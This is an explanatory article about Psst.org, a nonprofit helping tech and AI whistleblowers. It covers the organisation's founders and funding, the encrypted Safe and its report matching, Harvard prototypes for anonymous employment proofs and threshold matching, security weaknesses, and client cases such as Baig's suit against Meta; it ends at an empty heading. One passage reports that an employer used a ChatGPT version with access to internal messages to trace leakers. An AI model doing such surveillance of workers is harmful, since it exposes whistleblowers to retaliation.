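# Psst.org: a whistleblower nonprofit for tech and AI workers, and the views of its founders

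## What is Psst.org, and who founded and runs it?

Psst.org is an American nonprofit that gives free legal help to technology and government workers who have seen something worrying at work. Human rights lawyer Jennifer Gibson, writer Amber Scorah and former journalist Rebecca Petras founded it in September 2024. Its main tool is the Safe, an encrypted online deposit box where a worker can leave a concern and either ask for a lawyer straight away or wait until a colleague deposits something similar. Psst's donation page, *Psst.org*, lists the organisation as a Baltimore-based 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities.

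In a late-2024 fundraising appeal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, the founders wrote that they would begin with workers in "Big Tech, Big AI" and the places where tech and government meet. Psst's notice to such workers, *Psst… do you work at a tech or AI company?*, is meant for those who have a concern but are "not 100% sure it's a big deal" and do not want to lose their jobs over it. According to *Psst*, a profile in the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) directory, the team has long experience of conduct that is legal but that the public or a regulator ought to know about, a category that includes almost everything in AI because so few rules exist. The profile describes Psst as a poor fit for cases that involve classified information or an individual labour dispute, though its staff will refer the person to a specialist lawyer.

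A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation they know from the inside. Retaliation is punishment by an employer for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. Tech companies are able and willing to punish people who talk. Jones (2025), in the Semafor news article *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, noted that Meta had recently fired about 20 employees for sharing internal information with journalists and had sued a former executive over her memoir.

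Contracts can keep workers quiet before any of that happens. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing an employer's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even using public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, refused to sign one when he left. According to AIWI, he risked losing about $2 million in equity he had already earned, which was 85% of his family's net worth at the time.

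### The first-mover problem

Several people in a company may share a worry but stay silent because the first to speak bears most of the risk. *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes this first-mover problem from the worker's point of view. The worker may have only a fragment of the evidence and may think nobody else is concerned, and must also consider an NDA and the employer's monitoring software. Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who gave The Guardian more than 100,000 of the company's records in 2022, has admitted that he waited many months, hoping a colleague would go first.

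Gibson's example comes from Meta during the war in Gaza. In *Whisper Networking* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review profile, she described three insiders who each had one piece of information about how the company was moderating posts. Two went to different journalists and one to a civil society group, and "the story never came out".

These three had already got past the first-mover problem, since each had gone to somebody outside the company. By Gibson's account, they failed because nobody put their pieces together. The two problems are related. A worker who holds only a fragment has less to gain by speaking, because a fragment may not amount to a story, and just as much to lose. If the three had known of one another, each would have had better evidence and would not have been alone. The example rests on Gibson's word. She named neither the insiders nor the outlets, so nobody else can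 judge whether the three pieces would have made a publishable story.

Gibson thinks the fragments of information that individual workers hold are getting smaller. In 2021 Frances Haugen, then a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents and took them to the press. Gibson told GIJN that the industry responded by locking down information and watching employees more closely, and that people now come for help with something important but "not enough to risk everything". Jones also reported that companies were increasingly dividing up information internally, which makes it harder for one person to see the whole harm.

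Petras makes a related argument about numbers. Whistleblower support usually means trying to protect people who have already decided to speak. She argues that this cannot solve what she called "the supply issue" in her interview with CJR, because a handful of whistleblowers will never bring out enough information to hold large companies to account, however well they are supported. The founders are betting that more people will come forward if each has to share less and takes less risk. They could be wrong, since some people may stay silent out of loyalty or because they doubt that anyone would act on what they know, and coming forward with others would not remove either reason.

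Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the Boeing factory that built the 737 MAX, has endorsed the idea. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, an article from the Applied Social Media Lab, a Harvard group that works with Psst, he says that a link to other worried Boeing employees might have brought a fuller picture out earlier and potentially saved lives. Pierson sits on Psst's board and is describing something that did not happen, so his remark is more useful for explaining the idea's appeal than as evidence that it works.

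Other groups work on other parts of the problem. The Freedom of the Press Foundation runs SecureDrop, a system that carries material from anonymous sources to journalists but does not introduce sources to each other. The Signals Network supports individual whistleblowers with lawyers, housing and mental health care. AIWI publishes guidance for AI workers and refers them to lawyers and support groups, including Psst. Workers need this help finding support. In a survey discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with AIWI's founder Karl Koch, over 90% of respondents could not name a whistleblower support organisation. Psst differs from these groups in that it holds a worker's concern and looks for a colleague who shares it. The rest of its work overlaps a good deal with that of The Signals Network, because it too has lawyers and a small defence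 fund. According to AIWI's *Psst.org*, a guide for people seeking help, Psst decides case by case what to support, which can include court fees, living expenses, security and mental health care.

### The three founders

Gibson spent a decade at Reprieve, a human rights organisation, where she worked on cases of killings that governments carried out in the name of counterterrorism. According to Psst's staff page, *About US*, she investigated the cases of civilian victims of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Libya and took part in litigation before domestic and international courts. She has a law degree from Stanford, is licensed to practise in California, and works from the United Kingdom. After Reprieve she became legal director of The Signals Network, where she supported whistleblowers including MacGann. She says that in that job she kept seeing sources and journalists work on the same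 subject without knowing of each other.

Scorah came to whistleblower work by telling her own story and then helping others tell theirs. Turk (2025) recounts in *Shared Secrets*, a WIRED profile, that after her infant son died on his first day of day care in 2015, Scorah wrote an article about poor parental leave in America, which helped New York City's employees win better terms. In 2019 she published *Leaving the Witness*, a memoir of her departure from the Jehovah's Witnesses. She told WIRED that powerful organisations follow "a sort of playbook" to discredit people who expose them, and that those people's own communities may then turn away from them. She had also worked as a ghostwriter and co-founded Lioness, which began as a support organisation for whistleblowers and grew into an outlet for first-person essays. Her sources there ranged from shop workers to employees of well-known tech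 companies.

Petras is the organisation-builder of the three. A former journalist, she was a founding board member and director of Translators Without Borders, which provides translation for humanitarian work, and of the H2H Network, an association of humanitarian support groups, according to Back Channel's *The founders*. She then ran operations at The Signals Network while Gibson ran its legal work. Psst's staff attorney, Kristin Brown, also came from The Signals Network. Psst is therefore partly an offshoot of that organisation, started by people who had concluded that helping whistleblowers one at a time was not enough.

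### Leadership and board

Psst had no executive director for its first year and a half. The founders divided the work by profession, and AIWI's 2025 profile lists Gibson as legal director, Scorah as director of storytelling and Petras as "principal officer". Psst named Gibson executive director on 27 February 2026 in a press release, *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director* (2026). Mary Inman, who chairs the board, praised Gibson's "legal rigor, strategic judgment, and moral clarity".

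Inman is a partner at the law firm Whistleblower Partners and has represented whistleblowers for 30 years, many of them under American programmes that pay a reward for information about fraud. *About US* lists three more board members. MacGann and Pierson were whistleblowers themselves, at Uber and at Boeing. Kelly Richmond Pope, an accountant and fraud examiner, directed *All the Queen's Horses*, a documentary about the largest municipal fraud in American history. Board members also speak in favour of Psst in the press. When MacGann told GIJN that Psst was already solving the first-mover problem, the article introduced him as a former Uber executive and did not mention his seat on the board.

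It is not public whether Petras still holds any office at Psst. As of June 2026, the staff page listed Gibson as executive director and Scorah as director, but did not list Petras. The February 2026 release named her as a founder but gave her no current title. Her last documented act for Psst was signing its tax return of 10 November 2025 as treasurer. A recruitment notice on the same staff page, with a closing date of 1 February 2026, still refers to "two other co-Founders and directors" besides Gibson, although Psst may have reused older wording.

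She and Scorah are publicly listed as co-founders of another group, Back Channel, which wants to connect AI accountability organisations, their funders and workers inside AI companies. Its home page, *Keeping AI safe takes a coordinated movement*, describes a shared knowledge base, the Codex, that would show organisations what others have already done and show funders where the gaps are. Back Channel does not list receiving workers' reports or giving them legal advice among its services, so it looks more like a complement to Psst than a rival. In April 2026 the two women published an opinion article on Anthropic's AI model Mythos, *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, which argued that workers and watchdogs "need a seat at the table".

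Scorah's role at Psst is therefore a little unclear. Her author biography, Tech Policy Press' *Amber Scorah*, describes her as a co-founder of Back Channel who "previously" co-founded Psst. That may mean only that the founding came earlier, and Psst's staff page still listed her as a director two months after the joint article. It seems safest to treat her as a director of Psst with a second project.

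### Staff and money

Psst is small. In August 2025 Jones counted five employees, plus a network of outside lawyers who work for free or for a share of any award the worker wins. The June 2026 staff page also lists five people, including a law student on a summer fellowship. Psst does not pay its year-long legal fellows, who must bring funding from a university, a law firm or another institution.

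Nearly all the start-up money that Psst has disclosed came from one grant. On Manifund, the founders reported $400,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Fund, which CJR describes as a prominent regional charity, and $16,000 from individuals. The team declined to name the individual donors to CJR. Petras later told Jones that the money came from "a private tech foundation" and individual donors, which might loosely describe the same funding or refer to another funder. Donors to a whistleblower group can have good reasons to stay anonymous, but outsiders cannot check whether any of them has a stake in the companies that Psst's clients complain about or in those companies' competitors.

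The one tax return available, for 2024, does not quite match this account. *Psstorg Incorporated*, a page on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' filings, reproduces it. Psst reported revenue of $89,500 and expenses of $53,826, which left $35,674 at the end of the year. Most of the spending, $45,635, went to outside contractors. The three founders each reported working 40 hours a week without pay.

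Psst's reported revenue of $89,500 is too small to include a $400,000 grant. Psst uses cash accounting, which records money when it arrives, so the most likely explanation is that most or all of the grant came after December 2024. The grant could also have passed through another organisation. The return lists only $19,500 of the revenue as gifts and grants. It lists the other $70,000 as "program service revenue", which is income a charity earns from its work, although Psst charges workers nothing. The return does not show who paid.

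These figures cover Psst's first few months, before the Safe began taking deposits in January 2025. Siviq shows no return for any later year, and the release announcing Gibson's appointment mentions no new funder. The public record therefore doesn't show how much Psst has spent since it opened the Safe or how long its money will last.

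## How does the Safe work, and where can it fail?

Psst opened the Safe on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. On the login page, Psst asks visitors whether they are using an employer's computer, phone or network. Anyone who is should leave and clear the browser's cache, because the employer may already have logged the visit. A personal phone with a work app is unsafe too. For more anonymity, Psst suggests Tor Browser, which hides a user's network address from the sites they visit.

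The worker then decides what Psst should do with the deposit. It can go to Psst's lawyers immediately, or it can stay sealed unless somebody else deposits a similar concern. The login page also offers a third option, a date-stamped record that the worker shares with nobody and can use later. GIJN reported in its article on Psst's first year that this option was not yet working. Psst still listed it in August 2026, but the page that introduces the service mentions only the other two options, so it is hard to tell whether anyone can use it.

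The worker reaches the form only after choosing, according to CJR. Scorah said the order was meant to stop people from making mistakes before they realise that they are whistleblowers. The worker describes the concern in detail and can tag it by organisation, department and type. AIWI advises people to leave a Signal number or a Proton email address and not to attach documents. Any evidence therefore has to come later by another route.

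Someone who asks for a lawyer should hear back within three business days. For those who choose to wait, Psst's legal team compares tags by hand. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check that they concern the same thing, then contacts each depositor separately. Neither learns who the other is or what the other wrote. TIME reported that Psst brings the two together only if both consent. They can then take legal advice jointly, and may sue, go to a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator, or do nothing. If they choose the press, Psst approaches a reporter who specialises in the subject.

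### Information escrow and the software underneath

This arrangement is a form of information escrow, in which a third party keeps a report sealed until a set condition is met, in this case a similar report from someone else. Gibson told GIJN that she and her colleagues loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto Vault, a Project Callisto tool designed for college students reporting sexual assault. Callisto looks for students who have entered the same unique identifier for a perpetrator. Psst has a harder matching problem, because two engineers who both pick "AI safety" at a company of 50,000 people may be reporting unrelated problems.

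Cryptographers have worked on similar systems. In *SeCritMass*, Breuer (2024) designed a petition whose signatures stay encrypted until a set number of people have signed, and suggested misconduct complaints as one use. All signers endorse the same text, so nobody has to decide whether two entries match. But Psst's depositors write their own accounts, and for now its lawyers decide when the condition has been met.

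Psst built the Safe on Hush Line, an open-source tip line from the nonprofit Science & Design. The sender's browser encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Science & Design's *Set Up Message Encryption* describes one set-up in which the private key exists only in the recipient's email account, so the Hush Line server cannot decrypt the messages it stores. Science & Design's *Hush Line* page describes the tool as being for "one-way disclosures", so Psst's lawyers have to move to Signal or encrypted email for a proper conversation.

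The Open Technology Fund (2024) published a security review of Hush Line, but it covered an older version with no user accounts or database. Psst's Safe has accounts and stores deposits, so the review is reassuring about Hush Line's general approach but provides little evidence about the system Psst's depositors use.

### Who can read a deposit?

Psst's lawyers can decrypt what people submit to the Safe. TIME reported at the launch that the Safe was end-to-end encrypted but that a lawyer had access to the decryption key. AIWI's guide, as of July 2026, describes the legal team as the only people able to decrypt a request. End-to-end encryption normally keeps the company that runs a service from reading its users' messages. *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging*, a post on a cryptography blog, says that "service providers should not have access to your secrets". Psst runs the Safe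 and also receives the messages, so the encryption keeps out other people but not Psst.

Inman, the board's chair, gave a stronger assurance in 2026, saying that the keys stay locked until there is a match. Psst's published instructions don't describe such a lock. On Psst's *Whistleblower Support Directory* page, depositors answer a few questions "so Psst Legal team knows whether to unencrypt" the deposit, which leaves the decision with the lawyers. Inman may have been describing what the lawyers do in practice, or the next version of the Safe. Gibson told TIME that she wanted a system in which "even I don't see it unless there's a match", which suggests that the current Safe doesn't work that way.

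Psst has also given two accounts of what happens after a match. According to its home page, depositors can then choose to have their information decrypted and sent to the legal team. According to its login page, a lawyer first decrypts the information to confirm the match, then contacts the depositor. The login page is probably the better guide, because depositors who continue past it consent to the process it describes.

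Psst has not published how many people hold the key, where they keep it, or whether it would also open a private record. The lawyers evidently see the tags before they decrypt the description, since they use the tags to find matches. Tags for employer, department and type of concern could be enough to identify someone on a team of six.

### The Harvard prototypes

For four months in 2025, engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on tools that would reduce this need to trust people. They built prototypes for proving employment and for matching, according to the lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer at the lab, explains both in *Selfhood in the Shadows*.

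An anonymous report is more useful if the recipient knows that it came from inside the company. The obvious way to check is to send a confirmation message to the worker's office email, but that would also alert the employer. Trapp and her colleagues found three ways to check without alerting the employer.

One relies on the fact that large organisations own known blocks of internet addresses, so a server that receives a connection from one of Apple's addresses can infer that the visitor is on Apple's network. To hide the visit, the prototype uses domain fronting, in which the worker's device appears to contact an ordinary website and a relay service passes the connection on to Psst's server. The server then issues a signed token confirming that an anonymous user was recently on that network. This doesn't work for small firms without their own address blocks, and a guest on the office network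 could get a token too. It also requires workers to contact Psst over their employer's network, which Psst currently tells them never to do, and to trust that domain fronting will hide the visit.

Another method relies on a site, such as LinkedIn or GitHub, that has already verified the worker's office email. A browser extension records what the site sent to the worker's browser and produces a cryptographic proof that the account has a verified address at the company, while hiding the worker's name and the rest of the address. People who verified their address before leaving a job can still use this method, and former employees are often freer to talk.

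The last method uses an email that the worker sends from a work account to a personal one. Company mail servers add a cryptographic signature to outgoing mail so that recipients can detect forgeries. The tool generates a random grocery list, the worker emails it home, and the tool checks the signature and the list. The signature proves that the message came from the company, and the list proves that the person using the tool sent it. As Trapp describes it, the worker uploads the email itself, which would ordinarily include the sender's address, so whoever runs the checking server might learn a name that Psst never sees. The employer also keeps a copy of the email, although it would have to know what to look for to find it.

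### The Rendezvous Protocol

The lab's matching system, the Rendezvous Protocol, is supposed to keep a report sealed from everyone, Psst included, until enough similar reports arrive. It works like this:

1. The worker tags a report with a company and an issue, for example "Company Y, Fraud", and attaches a proof of employment.
2. The worker's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient can read it. The recipient could be Psst, another lawyer or a journalist.
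3. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to several servers, which different organisations run.
4. The servers hold the fragments and watch for other reports with the same tags.
5. Once enough matching reports have arrived, each server sends its fragments to the recipient.
6. The recipient's device rebuilds each report from the fragments and decrypts it with the private key.

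Two thresholds determine when the recipient can open reports. The report threshold is how many people must raise the same issue at the same company, and the recipient sets it at two or more. The server threshold is how many servers must release their fragments before the recipient can rebuild a report. Suppose Psst required three matching reports and used three servers, any two of which were enough. If only two workers reported the same issue, their reports would stay sealed even if every server was working. Once a third worker's matching report arrived, Psst could open all three, even if one server had broken down or its operator refused to cooperate.

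Secret sharing, the technique that inspired this design, makes the server threshold possible. In a simplified example, the secret is the number 7 instead of an encrypted report. The worker's device picks a random multiplier, 3, and forms the rule f(x) = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11 (arithmetic modulo 11). Server 1 gets f(1) = 10, Server 2 gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2, and Server 3 gets f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

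Any two servers can recover the secret, because two points determine a straight line. Servers 1 and 2 hold 10 and 2. The difference is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the multiplier is 3 and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. Servers 2 and 3 hold 2 and 5, which also differ by 3, so the secret is 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Servers 1 and 3 are two steps apart, and their numbers differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. Half of that is 3, so the secret is again 10 − 3 = 7.

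The information on one server reveals nothing about the secret. Server 1 has only the sum of the secret and the multiplier, which is 10. The secret could be 0 with a multiplier of 10, 1 with a multiplier of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Because the device chose the multiplier at random, each is equally likely.

The arithmetic enforces only the server threshold. The report threshold is a rule in the servers' software, so the operators of two servers in this example could ignore it and release their fragments early. Trapp points out that the report would still be encrypted, and they could not read it without the recipient's private key. But Psst has that key, so Psst and two cooperating operators could open a report that had no match. The protection depends on the operators being independent of Psst and of one another.

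Secure hardware could reduce that dependence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot inspect. It can also prove to a remote user which program it is running, so before sending anything, a worker's device could check that the server was running the genuine matching software. But the worker would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Trapp acknowledges that some manufacturers have had security flaws. She suggests using chips from several manufacturers alongside the Rendezvous Protocol.

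Applied Social Media Lab staff have published the prototype code and a live demonstration of the email method, and they link to a white paper on how an organisation like Psst could use the protocol. Psst does not appear to be using any of this yet. In June 2026 it was still advertising on *About US* for a software engineer to spend about three months building the next Safe with secure hardware, from specifications based on the lab's prototypes and the work of the security engineer Micah Lee. Psst's *Safe* page still lists encrypted pattern recognition as a feature of "upcoming versions", though Jones reported in August 2025 that an automatic matching algorithm was in development.

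Sunder, an earlier secret-sharing tool for newsrooms and their sources, never became established. The Freedom of the Press Foundation stopped work on it in 2019.

### Lawsuits and privilege

An employer could sue Psst to get the decryption key, as TIME noted at the launch. Psst's main defence is legal privilege, which keeps communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice confidential, so depositors who ask for contact, now or after a match, must confirm that they want legal advice. Privilege looks weaker for someone who saves a private record, because they have made no such request. Privilege also varies by country. AIWI's guide lists Psst's help as available worldwide, but its 2025 profile shows lawyers admitted only in California, New York and Washington DC. Privilege also protects only against "entities who respect legal norms", as TIME put it.

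Under the current Safe, an opponent who obtained both Psst's private key and the stored deposits could read everything. The Rendezvous Protocol would make this harder. A court could still order Psst to surrender its key, but the key would be useless without the fragments, so the employer would also have to pursue the server operators.

### Browser attacks

The Safe runs in a web browser, and the browser downloads the encryption code from the server on each visit. Someone who took over the server could alter that code and copy a report before the browser encrypted it. A malicious browser extension could do the same. TIME judged the Safe "marginally more vulnerable to attack" than an app such as Signal for this reason. Science & Design's *Hush Line Threat Model* assumes that the server's operators act in good faith and that the sender's computer is free of malware.

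Hush Line encrypts messages in the browser using JavaScript, and Psst tells visitors to enable JavaScript for end-to-end encryption. Psst also recommends Tor Browser for anonymity, but that browser's strictest setting turns JavaScript off. Hush Line can fall back to encrypting on the server, but the server first receives the report in readable form, so a worker who chose the strictest setting to be safer could end up trusting the server more.

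### Bad matches and planted reports

Matching can miss related reports or pair unrelated ones. Two people worried about the same product might tag their reports "fraud" and "AI safety" and never be matched. Two others might use the same tag for unrelated concerns, and a Psst lawyer would then decrypt both reports unnecessarily. Human lawyers can at least notice that two different tags might describe one problem. The prototype requires the same company and the same issue type, so it would miss the first pair and unseal the second. Gibson has sketched a version that uses closed, secure language models for matching. They could catch similarities that tags miss, but they would have to process every report's contents.

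An employer could also plant a report. The design appears to allow this, though no case is known. A loyal manager could deposit a vague concern under a tag that colleagues are likely to use, then wait for a call. The manager would pass the employment checks because they work there. Trapp writes that Psst's fieldwork found little risk of outsiders posing as insiders, and that lawyers or journalists would weed out spurious reports later, but the fieldwork finding doesn't cover real insiders acting for the employer. A call from Psst about a match would tell the manager that at least one colleague had complained. It would not reveal who, as long as the lawyers kept the two apart, so the colleague would be most at risk when both agreed to talk. The Safe's best protection is probably the lawyers' judgement before that meeting. Automating everything up to the match would preserve this protection,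 since a lawyer would still read the reports before introducing anyone. Requiring more reports for a match would make planting harder, but genuine matches would also be rarer.

### Retaliation, and Gibson's reply

Encryption doesn't protect a worker once the information is public, because the employer can ask who knew it. TIME reported that companies also use monitoring software and AI to look for unusual behaviour by staff. Members of a group are harder to identify than one person acting alone, which is much of the Safe's appeal, but three workers from a team of five are not well hidden.

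Gibson accepts that the Safe has these limits but argues that the status quo is riskier. If the public continues to depend on the shrinking number of people willing to wreck their careers, she told TIME, "there aren't going to be enough of them." This is a good argument for a worker who would otherwise say nothing or go to a reporter alone. It is weaker for someone who already wants a lawyer, as most of the Safe's early users did, because that person can contact Psst's legal team on Signal and avoid the browser risk. Accepting the extra risk benefits only people who want to wait for a match, and their chance of getting one depends heavily on how many of their colleagues also use the Safe.

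## What has Psst done for workers at tech and AI companies?

Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, Gibson told GIJN. Fifty-five people used a test version of the Safe, and the others presumably contacted Psst another way, such as through Signal. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, and the vast majority of new clients wanted to stay anonymous. Gibson said the Safe had found at least one match, but she could not give details.

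This is about two requests a week. The figures all come from Gibson and are for people who asked for help. Psst has not said how many people it took on as clients, how many went on to disclose anything, or which companies they worked for.

Gibson hoped to have "a couple of hundred requests coming in" by the end of year two, with more people using the matching function. She may have meant 200 requests in the second year alone or 200 in total, and a second year like the first would be enough to reach that total. The second year ended in September 2026 if she was counting from Psst's founding, or ends in January 2027 if from the opening of the Safe. Psst does not appear to have published any usage figures for 2026. In March 2026 its *Updates* page listed press coverage and interviews but no newer numbers, so it is unclear whether Psst met her target.

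### Why matches are scarce

A service as small as the Safe should expect few matches, and it has had one known match from 55 deposits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 people at a company share a concern, and that each deposits it in the Safe with probability p, independently of the others. A match requires at least two deposits. The chance that nobody makes a deposit is (1 − p)^20, and the chance that exactly one person does is 20p(1 − p)^19. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of two or more deposits.

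| Chance that each person deposits | Nobody deposits | Exactly one person deposits | Two or more deposit | Chance of a match for someone who has already deposited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 2% | 17% |
| 5% | 36% | 38% | 26% | 62% |
| 10% | 12% | 27% | 61% | 86% |

At 5%, the most likely result is a single, unmatched deposit. Doubling the rate to 10% more than doubles the chance of a match, from 26% to 61%, because a match takes two people. If Psst required three deposits instead of two, the chance at 5% would drop to about 8%. On a small team where only five people share the concern, the chance of a match at 5% is about 2%.

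The last column is more useful to a worker deciding whether to use the Safe. It gives the chance that at least one of the other 19 people also makes a deposit, which is better than even when p is 5%. But p is the chance that a colleague ever makes a deposit, so the wait could be long.

Even 10% is probably too high. If the 20 colleagues were like the people in the survey that Koch discussed, no more than about two of them could name any whistleblower support organisation. Those two would still have to think of Psst, decide to use the Safe and choose compatible tags. Gibson told GIJN that Psst needs to make more people aware of the matching feature. Greater awareness would probably increase the number of matches more than better software would.

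In practice, colleagues don't decide independently whether to make a deposit. A scandal at work could prompt several of them to do so in the same week, making a match more likely than the table shows, while a round of dismissals could frighten them all into silence.

The preference for immediate legal help also leaves fewer people waiting for a match. If most of the 55 depositors asked for a lawyer right away, at most 27 were waiting, and they could have worked for almost any tech company or government agency.

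### Microsoft and the oil companies

According to GIJN, Psst's first case concerned Microsoft's AI contracts with oil companies, which the journalist Karen Hao described in The Atlantic in 2024. TIME reported that Psst was representing a group of former Microsoft employees who had disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting AI as a way to decarbonise the economy. GIJN mentions only one whistleblower, but Gibson spoke to TIME about a group.

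The employees' complaint was about hypocrisy, and neither TIME nor GIJN describes the contracts as illegal. The employees therefore had no obvious regulator to tell, so the press was the natural route. Neither outlet reports a reply from Microsoft, a lawsuit or an official investigation, so the published story is the only known result.

Gibson thinks coming forward as a group protected these workers. Microsoft could not immediately tell who had supplied the information, she told TIME, "so they can't go after one individual". The members of the group could also talk to one another. Gibson had noticed in earlier cases that people who came forward together tended to do better than those who did so alone, whose former colleagues often stopped speaking to them.

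These workers were also protected because they had already left Microsoft. The company could not fire them, although a former employer can still sue over a broken confidentiality agreement. Their experience supports Gibson's view that a group is safer than an individual. But they came together before the Safe existed, so their experience doesn't show whether Psst can bring strangers together.

### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

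Psst's best-documented client is Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. In September 2025, he sued Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and four other executives, alleging that they had ignored serious security failures and punished him for reporting them.

According to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*, Baig says he found the problems soon after joining in September 2021. In an exercise with Meta's central security team, he discovered that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace. He also alleges that attackers were taking over about 100,000 users' accounts every day. He says WhatsApp had ten security engineers, while companies of a similar size usually had around 200. Baig believed that Meta was breaking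 securities law and a 2020 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

Baig first raised these concerns inside the company. He says his supervisor told him three days later that he was "not performing well". The same supervisor had praised his work three months earlier. Baig wrote to Zuckerberg in January 2024. That November he reported Meta to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, and in December he told Zuckerberg about the report. Meta told him in February 2025 that he would lose his job for poor performance, and CyberScoop reports that he left in April.

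Psst advised Baig on disclosure, took him on as a client and helped him find an employment lawyer who would bring the case at no cost to him, according to GIJN. Psst's press release, *Tech Whistleblower Support Organization Psst.org Appoints Jennifer Gibson as Executive Director*, credits Gibson with leading this work. She also spoke for him publicly, saying in Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) that Meta could have fixed the problems but had chosen to "attack the messenger". The law firm Schonbrun Seplow Harris Hoffman & Zeldes also represents him.

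WhatsApp denies retaliating. Carl Woog, a vice president there, called the case "a familiar playbook" in which someone loses a job for poor performance and then makes distorted claims. Another spokesperson, Zade Alsawah, disputed that Baig was head of security, saying Baig was a software engineering manager with several directors above him. In response, Gibson sent Bloomberg Government copies of emails in which Meta employees had called Baig head of security.

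WhatsApp's stronger argument is that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US Labor Department agency that handles many retaliation complaints, dismissed Baig's complaint in 2025. In a letter that WhatsApp gave to CyberScoop, OSHA wrote that his reports probably did not qualify as objectively reasonable under the law. It also saw no likely link between the reports and his treatment, mainly because Meta had repeatedly raised concerns about his performance or behaviour. It based this partly on documents Baig had supplied. Baig says some of his performance reviews marked him down for his security complaints. He took the case to federal court on the ground that the agency had not issued a final decision within 180 days.

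Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's retaliation suit against Meta on 23 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Baig was relying on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report certain kinds of fraud and breaches of SEC rules. Beeler found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported breaches of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures, or set out the elements of securities fraud or wire fraud. She dismissed the case without prejudice, so he could try again.

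By late October 2026, Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint. Meta was asking the court to dismiss it permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Meta argued that he was repeating theories the court had already rejected and had still not shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his reports.

Beeler's decision concerned whether Baig's reports were protected disclosures, meaning reports for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. It did not settle whether WhatsApp's security was as bad as Baig says, and a worker can be right about a danger even when the law does not protect the report.

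It is unclear whether Baig ever used the Safe. GIJN mentions his disclosure right after the number of deposits, but does not say how he first contacted Psst. Matching does not appear to have played a part in his case. He went to Zuckerberg and the SEC before the Safe opened, and he sued alone and under his own name. Psst gave him ordinary legal help for free and a lawyer who was willing to argue his side to reporters.

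### The Knot

Psst's website also lists press coverage of The Knot, a wedding-planning site. According to one headline, former employees claimed that the company had swindled its advertisers and fostered a "culture of fear". Another is about whether The Knot has a "fake brides" problem. Psst doesn't explain what it did for the workers or whether any of them used the Safe. The articles' inclusion shows that Psst's interest in tech extends well beyond AI.

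### Workers at frontier AI labs

There is no public record of Psst acting for an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, which are among the frontier labs that build the most advanced AI models. The Microsoft and Baig cases did not concern the safety of a new model. The former Microsoft employees disclosed how the company was selling AI, and Baig's complaint was about a messaging app.

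Psst wants clients from AI labs. "We need to understand what is happening inside of these frontier AI labs," Gibson told TIME when the Safe opened. Seven months later, she told Jones that the industry was developing AI "at breakneck speed without guardrails" and that its workers might not have good ways to raise the alarm.

Without a public case, it is hard to tell how many people at frontier labs, if any, Psst has advised. Its lawyers cannot reveal a client without permission, and nearly all their clients want to stay anonymous. If Psst helped an OpenAI engineer talk to a reporter, readers would probably see only a quotation from "a former employee". Psst could publish a yearly count of clients by type of employer, which would identify nobody if the numbers were large. But a count of only one or two at the labs might prompt an employer to start looking for them.

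Psst seems to have had many potential clients. In 2026 AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them. In six, people such as Haugen and Kokotajlo gave their names. In the other 16, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists over about a year (AIWI's examples date from March 2025 to February 2026). Six of the anonymous cases involved OpenAI and five involved xAI.

All six named people first spoke up before Psst existed. The anonymous sources came forward after Psst opened the Safe, so it could have helped some of them, but when AIWI announced the count, it did not say who had advised them. AIWI found that half of the named whistleblowers had legal support and thinks the true share is probably higher, because people do not always disclose such help.

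Workers can come forward in large numbers without an escrow. In one of AIWI's examples, more than 30 current and former xAI data labellers reported that Grok, the company's chatbot, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Journalists can gather sources themselves when many people have seen the same thing. The Safe should be more useful when only a few people know about a problem, but the table above suggests that matches are rarest in those cases.

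An insider might hesitate to contact a journalist alone because the employer could trace the leak. OpenAI's security team, for example, built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, then used it to work out which employees could have seen the information in leaked news stories. Such a tool would be more useful to the employer when fewer people had access to the information.

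### The resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

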